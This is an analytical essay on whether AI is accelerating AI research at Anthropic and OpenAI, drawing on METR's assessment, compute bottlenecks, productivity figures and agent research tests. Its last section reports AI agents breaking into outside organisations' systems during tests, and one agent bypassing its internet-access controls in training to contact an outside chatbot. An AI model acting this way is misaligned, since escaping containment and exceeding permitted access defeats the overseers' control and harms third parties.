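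The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

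METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress may not have accelerated as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

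METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration today. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone speeds progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is the figure the AI Futures Project uses. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR's staff that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic employees disagreed about how much AI contributed.

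The result surprised METR, which explains that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Without faster growth in compute, other inputs would probably have to grow a great deal for progress to accelerate clearly. If METR's estimate is right, AI labour may be such an input.

### The search for bottlenecks

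METR also "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz writes less cautiously that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", though he accepts that progress might still run into some.

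METR's finding is about bottlenecks that would prevent progress, but a shortage can slow research a great deal without preventing it. Suppose Anthropic's research would go four times as fast with unlimited chips but goes only twice as fast with the chips it has. The models would still improve quickly, and METR could correctly report that nothing was about to stop them. So the queues for experiments that Forethought heard about in its interviews are compatible with METR's result.

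Outsiders can check very little of this part of the assessment. METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could not describe details of the bottlenecks or its estimates of algorithmic progress. It warns that the public therefore has to trust its judgement much more than would be ideal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, midway through the work, a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

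Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

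Anthropic's earlier statements are a reason to want independent evidence. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public, according to Brinsa.

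Models' progress is getting harder for everyone to measure. Anthropic said in August that it had less confidence in its own assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer captured all of the models' gains. METR reached a similar conclusion about publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

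### Fast progress on growing hardware

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This addresses Todd's earlier suggestion that an unusually large training run might explain why Anthropic's Mythos model was ahead of the trend. But training compute still grew at about its old rate, so Anthropic did not double its pace on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware. Roughly, then, if the rate of progress before AI agents did much of the work is 1, each contributed 0.5. At the new rate of 1.9, hardware still contributes 0.5, so software contributes 1.4, or 2.8 times as much as before. If hardware then stopped growing and software kept up its new pace, total progress would fall from 1.9 to 1.4 times the old rate.

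However, software progress might fall below its old rate on fixed hardware if most of the gains depended on larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the past decade. The METR assessment can't show whether a slowdown is more likely than continued progress at the old rate, because Anthropic's hardware was never fixed while METR was there.

METR's finding is also only about Anthropic's training compute, not all the compute it uses. In 2026 Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and Todd points out that more revenue means more money for compute. Anthropic's experimental and inference compute may therefore have grown faster than before, even though its training compute did not. If so, part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI depended on extra chips to run the AI.

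METR saw figures that could help separate these effects, including training compute in several research areas and spending on agents over time. Anthropic could use the same records to compare areas where compute grew quickly with areas where it hardly grew. Similar acceleration in both groups would be much better evidence for a software-only feedback loop.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company crosses it when capabilities advance, or seem about to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Faster growth in compute does not count as a cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take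 part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. She may well be right, but a company can cross this threshold and still depend on a steady supply of new chips.

### More code and more experiments

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Faster coding therefore increases demand for compute. Suppose a researcher needs two days to code an idea and one day to run it. She tests one idea every three days and uses the chips a third of the time. If coding takes an hour, she can test nearly one idea a day, and she needs almost three times as much experimental compute. A team that works this way will soon have to queue for chips or choose its experiments more carefully.

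AI appears to increase individual employees' productivity much more than the company's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. If they are even roughly right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity led to about a twofold gain in the rate at which models improve.

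In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to judge their own gains accurately.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets a demanding standard for a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. The post calls a gain of this size very unlikely for the models Anthropic had then. A twelvefold gain would be extraordinary by this standard.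 Employees answering a poll probably have something narrower in mind, such as how fast they finish the tasks they now give to Claude.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He describes this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

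His argument depends on whether the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase would require coding to have taken seven-eighths of their time before. Such an increase is therefore evidence that researchers changed how they work, by writing code for ideas they would once have dropped.

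According to one reply to Kwa's note, this might not help much, because a team may test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. The extra code then mainly makes each idea easier to check, and the amount of code would grow much faster than useful results. Kwa assumes that quality stays the same, which rules out bad code, but good code for a bad idea also adds little to research.

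Anthropic's figures are also very weak evidence about σ. If research labour grew twelvefold while experimental compute stayed on its old path, research would be about 2.6 times as fast under the production function with equal weights and ρ = −0.4. With ρ = 0, a sevenfold gain in labour would have the same effect. Both results are close to the 2.8-fold faster software progress in the rough calculation above. An office poll is too imprecise to distinguish a twelvefold gain from a sevenfold one, so it can't show whether a fixed supply of chips would cap the speed of research.

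### Who chooses the next experiment

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact figures may be inaccurate, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

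If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work it leads and had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would make the whole only 1.35 times faster (1 / 0.74). To double the pace, most of the acceleration would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

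Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers only six months, and the index records who leads a piece of work, not how long the work takes.

OpenAI's agents still often need human help with research. The company said in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes still needed a person to step in, according to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security. By Naam's figure, agents in July could work fully independently with an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

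Both kinds of figure come from OpenAI's own research, so they are more realistic than most benchmarks. They also suggest that researchers' attention is a limit. If a researcher has to spend an hour instructing, correcting and checking an agent on each eight-hour task, they can supervise only eight such tasks a day, however many agents the company could run. Better agents would ease this limit, but more chips would help only if they made the agents more reliable.

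In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on complete research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers that people had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

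The agents used less than half of their API budget, which paid for running the model. If a shortage of inference compute had limited them, they would presumably have spent the rest on checking their results or trying another approach. More likely, they lacked the judgement to recognise that their work was unfinished or to see what else was worth trying. A second test on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

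Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred work that resembled their own. The test also doesn't cover larger experiments, such as those that need a thousand chips for a week, because its budget was for running a model. It is still useful because the agents had to decide when a result was good enough. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did well in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of choosing experiments, but feedback there was quick and results were easy to check. Judgement may therefore be improving quickly where a score shows whether an experiment worked, and more slowly where the researcher has to decide what counts as a good result.

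Better judgement in AI agents would not necessarily make chips less important. An agent that stops too early and leaves its budget unspent would, with better judgement, spend it all and then need more. At companies where experiments already wait for compute, agents with good judgement could save compute by skipping poor experiments, but they would also propose many more good ones. Which effect is larger depends on how many good ideas remain.

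### Pauses for security

The clearest interruptions to AI research in 2026 followed security incidents and had nothing to do with a shortage of chips. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

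OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that this time the company stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. OpenAI had the chips for this work but could not rely on the software that was supposed to contain the agents. AI systems can help write better containment software, and much of it needs no new hardware. But people have to be convinced that it works before they restart the training, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.
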